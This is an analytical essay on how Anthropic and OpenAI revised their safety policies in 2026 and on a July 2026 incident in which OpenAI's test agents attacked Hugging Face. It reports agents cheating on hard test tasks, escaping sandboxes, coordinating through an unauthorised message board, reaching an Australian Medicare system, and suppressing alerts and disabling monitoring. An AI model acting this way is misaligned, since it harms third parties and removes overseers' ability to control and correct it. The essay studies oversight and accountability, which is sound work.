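Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits significant information. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

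Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by waiting. Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

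Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in a post published the same day. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Governments have acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone, and RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

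Firstpost reported the change more bluntly, saying Anthropic had confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause and had cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old policy with modestly better safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. But he thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, and that it had already changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". On this view, a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that revises the promise at that point was never really committed to it.

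Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, because the public faces the combined risk from all of them. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it promised to pause regardless of what they did. It learned about the trouble with testing later, but that does not justify dropping the pause, because the old policy already said what to do when in doubt. The testing problem mainly explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade anyone else to act. The company could have kept the pledge in name by defining levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option and admitting the change openly.

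A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so a state fine for breaking a published framework may not apply to the promises in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when GPT-6 Astra arrived, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI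 must also have safeguards in place during development.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not decided which safeguards such a model would need, and promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

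On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, shows that some Astra training and testing continued under the new requirements while much of the rest remained paused. It also describes a two-week pause in some training, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would change the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

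On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, the first time the company had given a model that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. On a newer set of 20 flaws, it found and used two that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release but initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

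Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The company did not halt all development of Astra in August, but it had not yet declared the model Critical, and it had specified safeguards by the time it did. It wrote them quickly, in the 25 days after its first warning, although it had promised them 16 months earlier and had treated a model as High for cybersecurity since February. Because Astra already existed, the company was under pressure to conclude that whatever safeguards it had built were enough.

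Outsiders can hardly check that finding. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, had already criticized the framework for leaving unclear what level of assurance would suffice at High. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one in twelve got past this layer, though other layers, such as filters and monitoring, may stop some of those. The framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate. OpenAI's executives make the final decision after an internal safety group advises them.

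One of OpenAI's new rules is better suited to failures nobody has described, because staff can follow it without knowing what has gone wrong. If automated monitoring reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

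### What the triggers left out

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A failure mode that nobody has described cannot meet the first criterion, because nobody can yet trace its path to harm. Most slow harms do not meet the fifth criterion.

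OpenAI's original list of risks included persuasion, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had removed it. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria and that it would handle the problem through rules on how people use its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI still has responsibilities even if society has to deal with part of the problem. The main table of thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy covers weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no row for cyberattacks. Within months, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

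The companies had described other dangers without committing to firm safeguards against them. In 2025, OpenAI warned in its framework that a model good at hacking might escape the restricted environment in which it ran. Yet until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every test and training run in which models used tools.

People can also get used to a warning sign they see often. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that commitments written in 2020 would have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its makers. Models have since done so, and development continued. But nobody made that promise, and it is easy in hindsight to choose triggers that models have already passed.

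Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents, and that the worst risk may be one nobody has considered. But he argues that some safeguards, such as securing model weights, help against many dangers. The commitments can therefore be useful even if their triggers were written for the wrong danger, as long as some trigger makes the company build the safeguard in time.

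### Telling learning from retreat

Safety policies have to change as quickly as the technology does, so the timing of a revision is better evidence of bad faith than the revision itself. A company that loosens a promise a week before a release knows much more about what it will gain than one that does so long before any model comes near the promise's trigger. The promise can be treated as binding from the day the company can no longer rule out that a model has reached the trigger. It also matters whether the company cites evidence it lacked when it made the promise, and whether the change makes things easier for the company.

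| Change | Timing | New evidence offered | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces fixed tests, October 2024 | 7 months before Claude Opus 4 | Fixed tests became outdated | Mostly learning |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define the next tests early, March 2025 | 52 days before | Thresholds do not group neatly into levels | Unclear |
| Anthropic narrows level 3 security, May 2025 | 8 days before | None that is clearly new | Retreat |
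| Anthropic makes its pause depend on competitors, February 2026 | Before the higher levels, by its own account | Unclear tests, slow governments | Some of both |
| OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards, August 2026 | After it could not rule out Critical | Astra's results and the Hugging Face attack | Late tightening |

The timing of version 3.0 is the hardest to judge. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, but it also says some models had clearly approached its thresholds without definitely passing them. OpenAI's change came latest but made its rules stricter, which suggests poor preparation more than a weakening of its commitments.

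Companies could make such judgements easier by applying a loosened rule only to models whose training begins after they announce it. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the security standard in force before 14 May. For a year after changing a policy, companies could also publish whether the old version would have blocked each new release. Since a company could drop these rules as easily as the others, it would be better for a legislature to write them into laws such as SB 53.

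## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for serious alerts in response to a failure that its Preparedness Framework had not stopped. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and hundreds of the agents coordinated with one another. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. More than a dozen public bodies later sent demands or opened inquiries, mostly under laws much older than AI agents. The attack is therefore a rare chance to compare how quickly different arrangements deal with the same failure.

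### How much people already knew

The attack combined cheating on a test, escaping from a test environment, and coordinating with agents in other tests. People had described each of these before.

OpenAI had known about cheating since its boat-racing agent of 2016. In September 2024 it reported that when a hacking exercise was broken, its o1 model had got the answer through a part of the test system it should not have used. The July agents were also looking for answers, according to Fortune (2026). The difficulty of the test probably contributed to their persistence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

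OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model good at hacking might escape its test environment. In April 2026, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model went further than asked, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure had been a focus of the job.

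Coordination was less familiar, but a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed collusion among the ways groups of AI systems could fail. Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose agents were responsible, wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", in which AI agents carry out an attack on their own. The forecasters had presumably worried more about attacks by criminals and spies than about accidental ones by a company that had lost track of its own tests.

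Existing rules already addressed some of these warnings. The European Code of Practice and California's SB 53 deal with loss of control, and the Code also lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that companies should consider. But neither clearly required companies to monitor their internal tests as closely as their public products, though doing so would probably have helped most. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

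OpenAI's own staff had also seen part of the failure. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". The attack's scale justified that description, but people at OpenAI had already noticed the hazard, although nobody with authority had understood it.

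### From the first signs to the lawsuit

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents | −60 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | −46 |
| 18 June | OpenAI's agents gain access to an Australian Medicare system | −23 |
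| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, and later resumes the tests | −6 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | After an alert, OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly | 10 |
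| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 |
| 29 August | The European Commission sends its first binding requests for information | 49 |
| 9 September | Senators write to OpenAI | 60 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government about Medicare | 61 |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes during training | 71 |
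| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an inquiry | 81 |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks specific questions about the incidents | 118 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Counting from 11 July, Hugging Face took about two and a half days to respond and OpenAI took eight. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 54 days. The public bodies asked questions, demanded documents and sued, but none of these steps by itself stopped an agent, so their dates show only when each body started to act.

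### Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no special duty under AI law, but it had engineers, control of its own servers and customers to protect, which was enough to end the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff removed the agents, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not always do so before.

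To investigate the attack, the engineers used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the material was blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so the engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. This is another case of misspecification, since a rule against helping hackers hindered people who were trying to stop an attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer such restrictions.

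Despite its skill, however, Hugging Face could not determine on its own who was responsible. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents.

### OpenAI and its pauses

OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time. On 5 July it treated the trouble as a security problem in one internal service, fixed that service and resumed testing. After Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI took four days to make the connection to its own agents.

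California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had contained the attack days before OpenAI knew about it.

OpenAI then deactivated the model that had mainly driven the attack, as it reported in a 28 July update to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. It wrote clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the communication gap between the team that saw the problem in May and the managers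 who needed to know about it.

The new rules were tested on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the allegation is true and the alert counted as severe, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about an hour and a half.

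By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering all other use of its most capable models with tools, including training and testing. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

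No law required these pauses, and they probably did more to prevent another attack than anything officials did in the same months. But OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it would end. Its main safeguard may also be weaker than it looked in August. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites California's attorney general, who noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

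### Outside investigators

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had the skill to investigate but no legal power to do so, so they depended on OpenAI's invitation. On 29 July, 18 days after the attack began, OpenAI said it was working with them. Their 91-page analysis, published on 26 August, gave outsiders a detailed account of how the agents had worked together, something no regulator had produced.

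OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the signs in May, the Medicare access in June and the six days after the attack when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. With a wider brief, the investigators could have examined why the early reports led to no action, which matters more for preventing the next failure than the details of the attack.

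The disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed more than 140,000 runs and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. At about one run in 47,000, spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

### The states

State attorneys general used existing laws to respond to the attack. In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026), arguing that it might have broken general consumer protection and privacy laws. They told it to keep its records, protect employees who reported harm, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama separately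 issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general principles. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the community at large.

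Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument seems strong, because a court that asked only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable would not need evidence that anyone had predicted hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but its reply also makes the problem harder to call unforeseeable.

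Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, but the order to change practices is probably the more serious threat. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, a private lawsuit, which OpenAI calls without merit, had already asked a court to prevent a repeat of the attack.

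SB 53, California's law specific to frontier AI, was less useful. According to KQED, it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe and happened during a test. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because this test was not designed to provoke deception, but the state would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 keeps such reports confidential, so there is no public record of whether OpenAI filed one. The first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In August, OpenAI cited the attack when it asked California to strengthen the law, according to a blog post by Goryachev.

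### The European Commission

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, 22 days after the attack began. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The unit that received the new powers had 36 people, The Next Web reports.

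The Commission used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first binding requests to 29 August and says they covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Press reports in October had already presented the August requests as an inquiry into the attacks.

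Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty cannot solve that problem, because a company cannot report what its agents have done until it checks.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers tests at all. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. If judges accept this reading, it would close much of the gap in the Act, but the duties would begin only once the company had lost control of the model.

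OpenAI also filed an EU incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or fined anyone over the incidents.

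### Washington

In July no federal law required an AI company to disclose such an attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI says it did too. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether OpenAI had contacted the bureau. It is unclear whether the main federal hacking law applies, because it mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this attack.

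The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and can compel companies to answer questions. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it, and its start date cannot be used to measure how quickly the FTC responded. Because such investigations are mostly confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the FTC changed its questions after July.

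Congress has the widest powers because it can summon witnesses and write new law. Within about a day of OpenAI's admission, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Such letters can embarrass a company but do not change its obligations.

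### The Medicare case

OpenAI's agents gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access.

Of those 84 days, between 44 and 74 passed before OpenAI knew, depending on which day in August it found out, and the other 10 to 40 passed before it told the government. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the total to between 47 and 77 days. More than half the delay would have remained, because it came before OpenAI had anything to disclose. Such a law would be specific, but legislators could write it without predicting how AI might fail.

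If OpenAI had discovered sooner that its agents had gained access to the Medicare system, it might also have protected Hugging Face. The agents gained that access 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Noticing it at once would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop similar tests.

### A general duty or people with access

Supporters of general principles can fairly say that laws based on them already covered the attack. State officials used existing rules against nuisance and deception, while the law written for frontier AI apparently did not even require a report. If California wins, other developers will know they can be liable for what an agent does during a test, and may monitor their tests more carefully.

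But nobody can apply a duty without knowing who is responsible. Nobody knew until 20 July that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and finding out took engineers with access to the company's records. The duties also existed in May and June, yet OpenAI left these tests without the monitoring it already used elsewhere. Perhaps the company did not expect anyone to enforce the duties, since no state had brought such a case before.

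The two bodies that reduced the harm were the ones with engineers and control of the computers involved. Speed mattered because the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days. A regulator that takes seven weeks to send its first binding question can help only with later attacks. This is a reason to rely more on people with access and skill than on a duty that a court applies later.

OpenAI had plenty of access and skill but still missed the problem for weeks, partly because it did not look and partly because the people who saw something did not reach the people who could stop the tests. A government inspector working inside the company in May might have noticed the first messages, but even an expert could easily have underestimated them, as OpenAI's own managers did. The inspector would also have needed the authority to stop the tests, or a quick way to reach someone who had it.

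Finding out what else has happened may depend more on the law. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to the state. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public material and redacted documents. METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI let them see, and Hugging Face's engineers only their own servers, but a judge can order OpenAI to hand over the rest.
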